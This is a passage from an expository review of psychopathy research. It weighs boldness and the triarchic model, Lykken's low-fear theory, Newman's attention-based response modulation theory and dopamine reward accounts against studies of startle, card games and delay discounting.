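Comparing the PPI with other questionnaires has not settled the matter, because the correlations mainly reflect how each scale's designers had already defined psychopathy. Fearless dominance correlated .53 with the interpersonal and emotional factor of one well-regarded scale, in five studies with 1,274 participants, but only weakly with the equivalent factor of another. Lilienfeld and colleagues explain the difference by citing other researchers' data, in which boldness correlated moderately with scores on the first scale and not at all with scores on the second.

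### Does boldness make other traits more dangerous?

The most interesting argument for including boldness is that its effects may depend on a person's other traits. Nobody thinks boldness alone makes someone a psychopath, but it might be harmless in a considerate person and dangerous in an exploitative one, who could do things that others would be too nervous to try. A near-zero correlation averaged across both kinds of people could hide this difference.

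Statisticians test such a claim by adding a product term to a prediction. If F is fearless dominance and S is self-centred impulsivity, the prediction is

antisocial behaviour = a + bF + cS + d(F × S).

Each extra point of F then changes antisocial behaviour by b + dS. If d is zero, boldness has the same effect on everyone. The defenders expect d to be positive, which would mean the effect grows as S rises.

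Lilienfeld and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the published tests had so far found no such interaction. Although most tests found none, a few later studies found that, among people high in self-centred impulsivity, the bolder ones were more likely to fail in treatment, hold sexually predatory attitudes or commit planned aggression.

*Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems* (Weiss, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) then reported a much larger test. The team included Lilienfeld as well as Miller and Lynam, so it is hard to attribute the result to one side's preferences. They analysed questionnaires and interviews from 1,701 people in prisons and court-ordered drug treatment, along with FBI arrest records for 1,087 of them, which covered a little over two years on average.

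The product term was not significant for antisocial behaviour, drug and alcohol problems, arrests in general or arrests for violence. The study had a 96 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small interaction. Weiss and colleagues also added a squared term, F², in case boldness becomes harmful only at extreme levels, and found no sign of this. Self-centred impulsivity, by contrast, correlated .64 with antisocial behaviour, and the relation was steeper among the highest scorers.

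This is strong evidence against the idea that boldness generally makes impulsive people more antisocial, but weaker evidence about the mask. A charming offender may do as much harm as a clumsy one and get arrested less, and Weiss and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied whether boldness helps people deceive victims or avoid detection. They measured crime, aggression and drug use, but not how much the offenders cared about the people they had hurt.

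### The triarchic model

The triarchic model, which Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger published in 2009, keeps boldness in psychopathy, but as only one of three traits. Boldness is social confidence, resilience and a taste for adventure. Meanness is a lack of empathy and close attachments, contempt for others, and a willingness to exploit them. Disinhibition is poor impulse control, with hostility and trouble managing emotions. Boldness is nearly the same as fearless dominance, and scores on the two correlate at about .80 to .90.

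*Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (Roy, Mezhenska and colleagues, 2025) reports that proponents of the triarchic model regard its three traits as "building blocks" for the different kinds of psychopathy that writers have described, rather than as signs of one underlying condition. On that view, researchers should not look for a single core deficit, and meanness needs its own explanation.

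Later evidence has supported meanness and disinhibition better than boldness. *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (Sleep, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) found that boldness was associated mainly with good adjustment and only weakly with antisocial behaviour. Meanness and disinhibition both predicted harm, but their scales gave such similar results that it was hard to tell the two traits apart. This overlap is a problem for the model's supporters and for anyone hoping to use these scales to find separate causes of callousness and poor self-control.

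West, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, found that sexual aggression rose with meanness and disinhibition and fell with boldness. The evidence on boldness is mostly indirect, because only two of the studies measured the three traits. For the rest, West and colleagues estimated how much of each trait a psychopathy scale contains and checked whether scales with more boldness had weaker links to sexual aggression. But scales also differ in other ways that could affect those links. The PCL-R, estimated at 32 per cent boldness, relies on interviews and files, while a self-report scale estimated at 22 per cent relies on what people admit.

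Roy and colleagues criticize the questionnaire itself. Several studies have found that its items form six or seven groups instead of three, and that some of these groups have little to do with psychopathy. Roy and colleagues picked 23 items that resemble the content of the PCL-R and showed that they fit a four-part model with no separate place for boldness. But they had chosen the items to match that model, so the good fit is weak evidence against including boldness. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, published in 2026, also uses a four-part model, but includes boldness as one of the factors.

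The two sides now disagree less about the correlations than about the purpose of defining psychopathy. Someone who wants the definition to predict harm will leave boldness out, while someone who wants it to describe Cleckley's patients will keep it. The low-fear theory depends on the claim that fearlessness causes callousness, and the choice of definition doesn't affect whether that claim is true.

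### Heroes and psychopaths

Lykken suggested a test of that claim when he wrote that the hero and the psychopath may be "twigs on the same genetic branch". If he was right, bold people should perform more heroic acts than other people, and something other than boldness must determine which bold people become callous.

The evidence for the first part is reasonably good. Smith, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Are psychopaths and heroes twigs off the same branch?*, looked for the connection in students, members of the public and American presidents. The Association for Psychological Science reports that fearless dominance was associated with everyday heroism, such as giving first aid to a stranger, and, among presidents, with heroism in war. The presidential result needs some caution because it relies on ratings of 42 presidents by 121 biographers and other experts, and an expert who knows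 that a man was brave in battle will probably rate him as fearless.

Bold people also tend to choose risky jobs. *Fearless Dominance* (2016) lists police officers, lifeguards, bobsledders and fireworks technicians. Only some of these jobs involve saving people, which suggests that boldness makes people readier to take risks but not more concerned for others.

*Psychopathy and Pride* supports the same view. Participants reported how often they had done things like breaking up a fight or helping a distressed stranger. Those high in fearless dominance reported more heroic acts and also more antisocial ones, and the same people tended to do both. This may partly reflect opportunity, since people who are often around fights have more chances to stop one. Bold people reported less guilt than others, but low guilt was significantly more strongly related to coldheartedness and self-centred impulsivity.

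These results fit Lykken's remark about heroes but are hard to reconcile with his theory of psychopathy. He expected most fearless children to have ordinary parents who rely on punishment, which would put the children at risk of the whole syndrome, including the lack of remorse. If so, fearless adults should be noticeably more callous on average, but the correlation with empathy is only −.09.

Lykken's supporters have one good reply, which is that fearless dominance isn't really what he meant by low fear. He meant fear alone, but Miller and Lynam themselves point out that bold people have less anger and sadness, not only less anxiety. Fearless dominance also correlates only −.17 with constraint, the trait whose measure drew on Lykken's questionnaire, compared with −.54 for self-centred impulsivity. Of the three subscales, only Fearlessness comes close to his idea, and it measures the least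 healthy trait. In *Psychopathy and Pride* it correlated just .13 with healthy pride, while the other two correlated at least .60. Among the offenders whom Weiss and colleagues studied, it belonged about equally to fearless dominance and to self-centred impulsivity.

So critics who deny that fearless dominance measures fear cannot use its weak link with harm to refute Lykken. But Weiss and colleagues analysed the Fearlessness subscale separately and found that its relation to antisocial behaviour was weaker among the most fearless offenders, who on Lykken's account should have been the hardest to socialise.

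The dispute also casts doubt on the theory's best physiological evidence, which is that men with high Factor 1 scores react less to threats. Factor 1 includes items on charm and grandiosity, the parts of the PCL-R that overlap most with boldness. Lilienfeld and colleagues combined six studies and found that bolder people had a smaller startle response to threat (r = −.17), whereas Miller and Lynam had found almost no effect in three of those studies. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* reports that bolder adolescent boys similarly sweated less at unpleasant pictures, but not at pleasant or neutral ones. The weak reactions of men high on Factor 1 may therefore come from their boldness and have little to do with their callousness. If so, low fear could explain why some psychopaths are so calm and persuasive, but their indifference to other people would need another explanation.

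## The losing card game and the attention theory

Weak fear may explain why some psychopaths are so calm, but some researchers doubt that psychopaths have weak fear. The psychologist Joseph Newman, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued that they can feel fear much as other people do, but that a threat hardly affects them while they are concentrating on something else. If he was right, psychopaths seemed to lack fear in many experiments because they were concentrating on another task.

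### A game that slowly turns bad

In *Response perseveration in psychopaths* (1987), Newman, Patterson and Kosson had prisoners play a card game on a computer. Each man turned over one card at a time, won money on some cards and lost money on others, and could stop whenever he liked. The researchers had fixed the odds. Nine of the first ten cards won and eight of the next ten, and the number kept falling until the last ten cards all lost. If each card wins or loses one point, a player's total changes like this:

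| Cards played | Winning cards in the latest ten | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | +8 |
| 20 | 8 | +14 |
| 40 | 6 | +20 |
| 50 | 5 | +20 |
| 60 | 4 | +18 |
| 80 | 2 | +8 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 |

The best time to stop is after 40 or 50 cards. Nobody told the men this, so they had to work it out from their growing losses. Psychopathic prisoners played more cards than the other prisoners and lost more money. In another version, the computer showed the results so far and made each player wait five seconds before the next card, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

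Psychologists call it response perseveration when someone keeps doing something that is no longer being rewarded. The psychopathic men evidently understood the game well enough to stop in time, because they did so when the computer made them wait. The wait did not raise the stakes or make losing more unpleasant. But it may not fully explain why they stopped in time, since the display also made a losing streak easier to see.

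Playing the game for too long may reflect recklessness more than callousness. Moltó and colleagues gave the game to prisoners in 2007 and found that playing too long was associated with the impulsive and antisocial features of psychopathy, and with a failure to reflect after wins and losses.

### The same fine, with and without a prize

Schmauk had found in 1970 that psychopathic prisoners learned normally when a mistake cost them money, yet Newman's card players also lost money and did badly. The two results are consistent if the kind of punishment matters less than whether there is something to win. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) tested this with 60 white male prisoners, who had to learn by trial and error when to press a button and when not to.

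In one condition, a correct press won money and a wrong press lost it. In the other, the men could only lose money, either by pressing at the wrong time or by failing to press at the right time. Psychopathic prisoners made more wrong presses than other prisoners in the first condition but did as well in the second. If they were generally unable to learn from punishment, they should have done worse in both.

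The result has two possible explanations. The men may have been so focused on winning that they barely noticed the losses, or they may have noticed the losses but wanted the money too much to hold back. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) measured heart rate and response speed to try to distinguish between these explanations and a third, weak fear. In their first study, the results for psychopathic offenders with low anxiety fitted both strong attraction to reward and poor use of outside information. The second study did not clearly support any of the three explanations.

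Intelligence could also affect performance on such tasks. In *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, Epstein, Poythress and Brandon found that people who reported more psychopathic traits pressed more often when they should have held back, but were no more likely to miss presses they should have made, as Newman would expect. However, intelligence confounded the relation between psychopathic traits and wrong presses, so the errors may partly reflect how quickly people learn rules.

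### How the attention theory works

Newman called his account the response modulation theory. "Response modulation" means briefly shifting attention away from what one is doing to judge whether to continue. The name comes from research on the limbic system, a set of deep brain structures that includes the amygdala. In 1980, Newman and Ethan Gorenstein used this research to explain several kinds of human impulsiveness.

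When a burglar climbs through a window, his goal determines what he looks for, such as a laptop or a way out. Newman calls this his dominant response set. A camera above the door is irrelevant to finding the laptop, but most burglars would glance at it without deciding to. The glance interrupts their search, and they consider what the camera means and perhaps leave. If they carry on and the police catch them, they will connect the arrest with the camera and be more careful next time.

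According to the theory, a burglar with psychopathy doesn't make that glance, so the burglar doesn't pause or weigh the risk, and later has a weaker memory connecting the camera with the arrest. Arnett and colleagues had this missing pause in mind when they measured prisoners' reactions to losing money. If the missing pause is the problem, a person could feel a punishment strongly and still learn little from it.

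In *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology*, Newman, Hiatt and MacCoon describe the process in terms of networks of brain cells. Several networks are active at once, and the most active one largely determines what a person does. It also attracts most of the person's limited attention. Normally, a strong conflict between two networks draws extra attention, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. The person can then strengthen the weaker response until it overrides the other.

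This process can fail for different reasons. Newman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which drunk participants, under a heavy mental load, kept making whichever response was dominant, even when that response was to do nothing. Alcohol had left them with too little capacity to do otherwise. A psychopathic person may have enough capacity but not redirect it, because the signal that should draw their attention has too little effect. This would explain how someone can be clever and organised in pursuing a goal but fail to notice the harm or danger it involves.

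### From reward to an early bottleneck

The early theory was mostly about people chasing rewards. Newman later widened it to people concentrating on anything, with or without a reward, and placed the failure earlier in time. In this version, attention works like a bottleneck. Once a psychopathic person starts concentrating on one thing, other information gets too little processing for the person to weigh or ignore it, whether it is frightening, sad or neutral.

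The bottleneck version makes the unusual prediction that psychopathic people should sometimes do better than others, because failing to take in outside information is an advantage when that information is only a distraction. In 2004, Hiatt, Schmitt and Newman found signs of this in variations on the colour-naming task. Psychopathic offenders had the usual difficulty when the misleading word was printed in the colour they had to name, but when the word was printed apart from the colour, it interfered less with their answers than with other prisoners'. Neither weak fear nor a strong desire for reward obviously explains this result.

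*Impaired Integration in Psychopathy*, by Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman (2015), moves further from the original idea. It proposes that psychopathic people are slow to combine information because networks in their brains coordinate poorly. A psychopathic man might see a raised hand and a flinch but be slow to connect them as parts of one frightening scene. This version is meant to explain both the emotional and the attentional evidence, but it is harder to refute because almost any social judgement requires combining information.

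### Fear that returns when people look at the threat

In 2010, Newman, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues tested the attention theory without offering a reward. They showed 125 prisoners a series of red and green letters and warned them that an electric shock might follow a red one. Like Christopher Patrick, they used the startle reflex. They measured how much harder the men blinked at a sudden noise when a red letter was on the screen.

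Sometimes the men had to report the colour of the letter, which was also the sign of danger, and at other times they had to report something else about it, such as whether it was a capital. When they reported the colour, the psychopathic prisoners' blinks strengthened as much as the other men's. When they reported something else, the threat affected the psychopathic prisoners' blinks much less. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used Factor 1 scores instead of total PCL-R scores.

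Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman then tested 87 other prisoners in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011). They varied the instructions and whether the sign of danger appeared before or after the information the men needed for another task. The psychopathic men showed weak fear in only one of the four conditions, when the sign of danger appeared after they had begun to concentrate on something else. A general deficit in fear should have shown in all four conditions, whereas an early bottleneck in attention should matter most when attention is already occupied.

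The researchers also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. When the threat came first, psychopathic men with good working memories could still reduce their startle response by keeping their minds on the other task. These men may therefore concentrate too well, and poor concentration seems an unlikely cause of their fearlessness.

The same laboratory reinterpreted Patrick's finding that unpleasant pictures fail to strengthen the blink in psychopathic offenders. Patrick's participants had no competing task, which looks like a difficulty for the attention theory. In 2013, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman found the usual deficit when pictures were new but not when prisoners had seen them before. They suggested that a new picture has so many details to take in that they occupy attention. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*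 lists this work among the laboratory's evidence that the fear deficit is secondary to a problem of attention.

Anton, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2012) extended the startle experiments to women in prison. After they controlled for symptoms of antisocial personality disorder, the more psychopathic women reacted more strongly than the others when attending to the threat, and less strongly during a demanding task that drew their attention elsewhere. The first result is more surprising, because it means some psychopathic people may have an unusually strong fear response when they attend to danger.

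### Why this threatens the low-fear theory, and what Lykken could reply

Earlier difficulties for Lykken concerned the consequences of low fear. Fearless people could be kind, and psychopathic men could learn when money was at stake, but a defender could still say that psychopaths lack fear. The startle experiments challenge that claim with the measure that had best supported it. With the same men and the same shock, a change of instructions was enough to restore a normal reaction. The mechanism that produces fear therefore does not look broken, and it may not even have a low setting if the difference lies in what reaches it.

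Hamilton and colleagues extend this argument to the older findings on passive avoidance and sweating, saying that these deficits also disappear when emotional information is the main focus of attention. The claim is slightly overstated for sweating, because the second study by Arnett, Smith and Newman was unclear.

Lykken's supporters can reasonably reply that low fear causes the attention bottleneck. In most people, danger captures attention even when they are busy, and this is probably part of what fear does. A weak fear signal might affect someone who is already looking at the threat but fail to pull his attention away from something else. The startle experiments would then be measuring the same deficit in a more revealing way. This reply cannot easily explain psychopathic people's unusual handling of neutral words and colours, but it could be correct for fear.

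The timing of responses does not settle the dispute either. *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* points out that theories of weak emotion and theories of poor attention both predict a problem that fades if a stimulus is long or strong enough. Several studies have found that psychopathic people's bodies react weakly to emotional material for roughly the first two seconds and normally afterwards. Either a slow emotional system or attention that is slow to shift would produce this pattern.

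Fear conditioning experiments are harder for Newman's theory to explain. The psychopathic men whom Birbaumer and colleagues scanned in 2005 knew which faces came before pain, so they had evidently paid attention to the connection, but they did not sweat at those faces. A later paper, *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances*, found no conditioned sweating across a group of highly psychopathic criminals. The reaction was weakest in the men with the highest scores, especially on the emotional items of the PCL-R. Men with the weakest bodily reactions even rated the threatening faces as more unpleasant, perhaps because they knew what a normal person would say. Newman could argue that knowing about a connection is different from attending to it at the right moment, but that would complicate his theory.

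Other researchers have found the reverse. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that psychopathic people with low anxiety learned to sweat at a signal of danger, and that the signal had a larger effect on the amygdala in psychopathic participants than in the comparison group. Lykken's theory can't explain this result, because psychopathic people with low anxiety are the ones it describes best. The attention theory can explain why some experiments find a deficit and others don't only if the experiments differed in where they directed attention.

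An attempt to reproduce the effect of attention with another measure, pupil size, also failed. People's pupils widen when they see something emotional. Burley and colleagues tested whether directing attention would reveal a difference linked to psychopathy in how pupils respond to unpleasant pictures, and found none, according to *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*. Pupils and blinks measure different things, so this was not a direct repetition of the startle experiments. Those experiments came mostly from Newman and his collaborators, so an exact repetition in prisoners by an unconnected group would be more useful than another variation.

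Researchers had not settled the matter by 2025. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes most studies of bodily reactions as supporting Lykken's view that psychopathic people respond weakly to threat, but it presents attention as a serious alternative explanation for the weak response. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* describes a newer study in which 108 adults chose between staying with a familiar option and trying others. They played for money or for personal rewards and painful shocks. The researchers adjusted the shocks for each person, so the results can't be explained by psychopathic people simply feeling less pain. But the study varied what people could win or lose, not what they attended to, so it does not separate the two theories as the startle experiments do.

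### Ninety-four samples and an argument about the average

Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined published and unpublished results from 94 samples totaling 7,340 people. The correlation between psychopathy and poor response modulation was .20, which they called a small to medium effect.

Two details favour Newman's attention theory. The deficit appeared in tasks with no emotional content, which a theory of weak fear would not predict. It was also associated with both dimensions of psychopathy, whereas weak reactions to threat were associated only with Factor 1 in the studies that Kozhuharova and colleagues combined. A single attention problem might therefore contribute to both callousness and recklessness, as a core deficit should. But with an effect size of .20, it could explain only a small part of either, unless the laboratory tasks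 measure it very poorly.

Smith and Lilienfeld had serious reservations. Two statistical checks suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the true correlation may be smaller. The results also varied with the task, the measure of psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. The variation with race matters because some of the founding experiments, including Newman and Kosson's, tested only white men. Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the theory conflicts with several well-replicated findings and is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole, although its later versions might help with treatment.

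Newman and Baskin-Sommers replied that Smith and Lilienfeld had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it. A task can be a poor test of response modulation even if its designers had the theory in mind, and the theory had changed a good deal since 1980. They also accused the reviewers of misunderstanding the theory's predictions about passive avoidance and of favouring the low-fear model. They welcomed the finding that the deficit appears in children and adults, in both sexes, and with neutral material.

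The reply is right that an average is a poor test of this theory. The theory's distinctive claim is that a deficit appears in one condition and disappears in another, and a correlation averaged over many tasks can't show that. But the complaint about a changing theory also works against Newman. Supporters can't use early results about rewards and later results about perception as evidence for one mechanism unless they explain how it produces both.

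Treatment can also test the theory, because if attention is the cause, training it should change behaviour in ways that other training does not. In 2015, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman gave offenders computer exercises designed for their particular problems. Psychopathic offenders practised noticing information outside their main task, while offenders with other impulsive traits practised controlling their reactions to emotion. Training matched to an offender's problem improved his performance on the exercises and on tasks he had not practised. This suggests that the deficit can change, but doing better on a laboratory task does not show that an offender will treat a partner or a stranger less cruelly.

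### Failing to shift is different from failing to stop

People often describe Newman's theory as a theory of poor self-control, and common tests of self-control look much like his experiments. In a go/no-go task, participants press a button each time a letter appears, unless it is a particular rare letter. In a stop-signal task, they begin to press and must cancel the movement when they see or hear a signal. Both tasks measure response inhibition, the ability to suppress an action that has become automatic.

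Newman and Kosson's participants had to learn from their losses when pressing was wrong, while they were busy trying to win. In an ordinary go/no-go task, the experimenter explains the rule at the start, so participants are already watching for the letter that means "stop". Psychopathic people should have little trouble with such a task if their only problem is failing to notice things outside their goal.

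In *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined 17 studies of these tasks with 1,394 participants, excluding experiments with trial-and-error learning or reward and punishment. People with stronger psychopathic traits were slightly worse at holding back (r = −.14). If half of all participants did badly, this would mean that about 57 in 100 high scorers did badly, compared with 43 in 100 low scorers. The effect did not differ significantly with emotional content or between Factor 1 and Factor 2 traits.

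That is a weak effect for a trait that is supposed to make people reckless. Among offenders it was uncertain whether there was any effect, since the plausible range for the correlation ran from −.34 to .07. The typical study had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of the average size, and Gillespie and colleagues calculate that a study would need 301 participants for an 80 per cent chance. They doubt that poor inhibition is central to psychopathy. Because their result concerns a different ability from the one in Newman's theory, it neither supports that theory nor rules it out.

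Researchers now treat these abilities as distinct. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, analysed inhibition, planning, shifting and working memory separately. *Aberrant response inhibition and task switching* measured both shifting and stopping in 16 people with psychopathic traits and 22 healthy people. Those with psychopathic traits switched between tasks as well as the healthy group did, except when the screen contained conflicting information, and then they also failed to adjust their speed. This resembles the missing pause in Newman's theory. But they also made many errors on a go/no-go task, so the problems with shifting and stopping occurred together in this small group.

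### Callousness when there is nothing to gain

According to the attention theory, a person could have every normal social drive and still behave like a psychopath. He may be capable of fear, pity and guilt, but while he pursues a goal, the information that would arouse them has too little effect on him. The essential component is therefore the shift of attention that lets those feelings interrupt him. By the same reasoning, programmers could give a brain-like AGI a suitable social reward and still get callous behaviour if the system did not register another person's distress while working on something else.

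The theory gives a believable account of a robbery. A man who wants a wallet watches the victim's hands and the street, and hardly notices the victim's terror. The theory also fits some evidence that psychopathic people react more normally when someone directs their attention to an emotion. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) found that highly psychopathic offenders could increase their brain responses to unpleasant pictures when asked to try.

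The attention theory does not as easily explain why the robber would feel nothing that evening, when he has the money and is telling a friend about the victim's face. He is now attending to the victim's terror, because he is talking about it. Lack of remorse is a central feature of Factor 1, and clinicians usually observe it by asking an offender directly about the people he has hurt, which also draws his attention to them.

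A defender of the theory could say that the damage happened in childhood. A boy who never took in his sister's crying while he was grabbing her toys would not have learned to feel bad about grabbing, and directing his attention twenty years later would not make up for that. This may be true, but then the adult's lack of feeling is real and lasting, even if poor attention first caused it. The defender would also have to explain why the boy learned so little the many times an adult made him stop and look at his sister. The defender could say instead that the robber is still pursuing a goal in the evening, such as impressing his friend. But people nearly always have some goal, and if any goal counts, the theory can explain every case of callousness after the fact.

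Manipulation is also hard for the attention theory to explain. A swindler who preys on lonely people has to watch for signs of loneliness and trust, so he pays close attention to his victim's feelings. If attention were all he lacked, he should be more likely to feel pity than a thief who barely looks at anyone. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* reports that psychopathic offenders' frowning muscles responded normally to angry, happy and sad faces, and offers two explanations of how such people could still ignore others' feelings. They might fail to attend to those feelings when making a decision, or they might know about them and not care. The second explanation seems to fit the swindler much better.

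## Dopamine, reward seeking and the theory of excessive approach

According to the theory of excessive approach, people with psychopathy can feel everything other people feel, including fear and pity, but the prospect of a reward motivates them so strongly that these feelings seldom stop them. A swindler who sees that his victim is lonely and takes her savings anyway, for example, may simply want the money very badly. Psychologists speak of reward dominance when someone faces possible gains and losses together and acts mainly on the gains. A common test of it is Newman's card game, in which psychopathic prisoners kept playing as their winnings shrank.

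### Amphetamine and the prospect of money

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from a 2010 study by Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues on dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps to make rewards worth pursuing. Volunteers from the general public with no history of drug abuse filled in the PPI questionnaire, which gives separate scores for fearless dominance and impulsive antisociality.

Thirty volunteers had one brain scan after a placebo and another after amphetamine, which makes brain cells release dopamine. The dose was about 30 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. They also received a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so the more dopamine the drug released, the less tracer could attach. The researchers compared the two scans to estimate how much dopamine the drug released in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes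 active when people expect a reward. It is part of a larger area called the ventral striatum.

Volunteers who scored higher on impulsive antisociality released more dopamine there. Fearless dominance was unrelated to the release, even by a lenient statistical test.

In a second task, 24 volunteers in a scanner saw cues showing whether they could win money on the next trial. While they waited, activity in the right nucleus accumbens correlated .63 with impulsive antisociality and −.02 with fearless dominance. On the left side, the correlations were .44 and −.18, and the .44 was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Eighteen people completed both parts of the study, and those who released more dopamine also responded more strongly to the prospect of money (r = .49).

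Neither trait was related to brain activity after people learned whether they had won. Impulsive people may therefore want money more than others without enjoying it more when they get it. The main results held after the researchers controlled for general impulsiveness, novelty seeking and extraversion.

The correlation of .63 is much larger than most in psychopathy research, but with only 24 people the true value could plausibly lie between .30 and .82. Few of the volunteers, if any, would have reached the PCL-R cut-off. The result concerns the reckless side of psychopathy, so it reveals little about callousness.

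### How a strong pull can look like weak fear

Buckholtz suggested that people with a very reactive reward system may be "less able to shift their attention until they get what they're after", according to HealthDay's *Psychopaths' Brains May Focus Solely on Reward*. If so, the fixed attention that Newman described could result from strong wanting. Someone intent on a reward might also seem fearless and learn little from mistakes, even with a normal capacity for fear.

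The psychologist Jeffrey Gray had provided a framework for this idea from 1970 onwards. He proposed that the brain has a behavioural approach system, which drives people towards rewards, and a behavioural inhibition system, which holds them back from acts that might bring punishment. He identified the inhibition system by studying the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. In later versions of the theory, the inhibition system responds to conflict between goals. For instance, an animal that finds food near a predator stops, becomes alert and checks the danger before it moves. The theory also includes a third system, which controls fighting, fleeing and freezing.

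In 1980 Don Fowles suggested that psychopathic people have a weak inhibition system, which is close to Lykken's theory put in Gray's terms. According to the theory of excessive approach, the problem is instead that their approach system is too strong. A study of students cited in *Sex Differences in Aggressive Traits and Superior Temporal Cortical Responses* gives this theory some support. Planned aggression was associated with scores for the approach system but not the inhibition system, while angry, reactive aggression was associated with both.

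A simple calculation shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a man could steal something worth 30 points to him, at a risk that amounts to a loss of 40. If g is the weight he gives to gains and l the weight he gives to losses, the theft is worth

g × 30 − l × 40,

and he steals if the total is above zero. The table compares a typical man with one whose weight on gains is doubled and one whose weight on losses is halved. It also shows how each would respond if he had to make an effort to win something, with no threat involved, or to avoid a loss, with no prize involved.

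| | Steal: gain 30, risk 40 | Work for a gain of 30: effort 40 | Work to avoid a loss of 40: effort 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (g = 1, l = 1) | −10, no | −10, no | +10, yes |
| Strong pull (g = 2, l = 1) | +20, yes | +20, yes | +10, yes |
| Weak fear (g = 1, l = 0.5) | +10, yes | −10, no | −10, no |

Both unusual men steal. They would also make the same choice about any other theft, because the decision depends only on the ratio of g to l, which is 2 for both. An experiment that mixes gains with losses therefore cannot show which weight is unusual. The experimenter has to test gains and losses separately, measuring how hard people will work to get a gain and to avoid a loss. This method assumes that effort is equally unpleasant for everyone.

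In Newman and Kosson's 1986 experiment, which came close to the last column of the table, psychopathic prisoners did worse than others only when there was also money to win. This fits a strong pull from reward better than a weak fear of loss, though it also fits Newman's attention theory. Other evidence points towards weak fear. Psychopathic offenders reacted weakly in Hare's countdowns to an electric shock and in Patrick's startle experiment, and a strong approach system cannot explain this because neither experiment offered a reward.

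A signal of something unpleasant normally makes people slower to act, even if the action has nothing to do with the signal. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, found that this effect was weaker in violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies. Psychopathic people may therefore be both strongly drawn to rewards and less inhibited by threats. Buckholtz's own proposal combined an overactive response to expected rewards with reduced sensitivity to punishment and to other people's emotions, so the claim that nothing is missing goes further than the dopamine researchers did.

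### Money now or money later

Buckholtz later moved to Harvard and tested the idea in prisoners. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017), the team drove a scanner in a tractor-trailer to two medium-security prisons in Wisconsin, where 49 men chose repeatedly between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later.

Researchers describe such choices with a discount rate, k, which measures how fast a reward loses value as the delay grows. A common formula for the present value V of an amount A after a delay of D days is

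V = A / (1 + kD).

A fairly patient man with k = 0.01 values $20 in 60 days at 20/1.6, or $12.50, so he would refuse $10 today and wait. A man with k = 0.05 values the same $20 at only $5, so he would take the $10.

In *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017) report that activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the value of the options more strongly in men with higher psychopathy scores. These men also had a weaker connection between the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, meaning activity in the two regions rose and fell together less closely. In less psychopathic men, a stronger connection went with a smaller value signal in the nucleus accumbens, as if the prefrontal cortex were restraining it. This pattern disappeared as psychopathy increased. Men with a weaker connection also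 had more convictions.

Buckholtz proposes that the prefrontal cortex helps people imagine the consequences of an action, and that the striatum uses this information to adjust how attractive the action seems. Without this information, a reward available now looks better than it should. This is a different fault from an overactive dopamine system, because the striatum could be normal but lack information about the future.

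Two findings fit this explanation poorly. Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Value preference in forensic population*, reviewed 25 studies of how offenders value delayed rewards. In their entry for 49 American prisoners, which matches the Wisconsin experiment, they report no significant relation between a man's discount rate and his number of crimes. Convictions were related to the brain connection but not to the impatience that should link the two. Five patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a weaker striatal response to the prospect of money than 14 healthy people. If that region mainly restrained the striatum, damage to it should have made the response stronger.

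Impatience does seem to be linked to crime in general. One study in the review followed 411 British men for decades and asked them questions such as whether they would rather have £10 now or £20 in a year. The men who wanted the money now had more convictions, even after the researchers allowed for other known risks. Sebalo and colleagues conclude that steep discounting is associated with crime, but only weakly with violence.

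The results for psychopathy are different. In a study of 158 prisoners, psychopathic men with low anxiety took the immediate reward less often than other prisoners with low anxiety. In another study, of 53 prisoners, the callous men with low anxiety were the most willing to choose the longest delay. Sebalo and colleagues rated the larger study as poor quality, and a third study found no difference between psychopathic offenders, other antisocial offenders and men without convictions. Even so, there is little sign that the calm, callous offenders who best fit Cleckley's description are unable to wait for a reward.

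The review also reports that methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, made 11 convicted men choose the immediate reward less often. If their impatience came simply from too much dopamine, the drug should have made it worse. This result does not refute Buckholtz, because dopamine has different effects in different brain regions and at different doses, but "too much dopamine" is at best a crude summary of what goes wrong.

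### Do psychopathic people have stronger reward responses?

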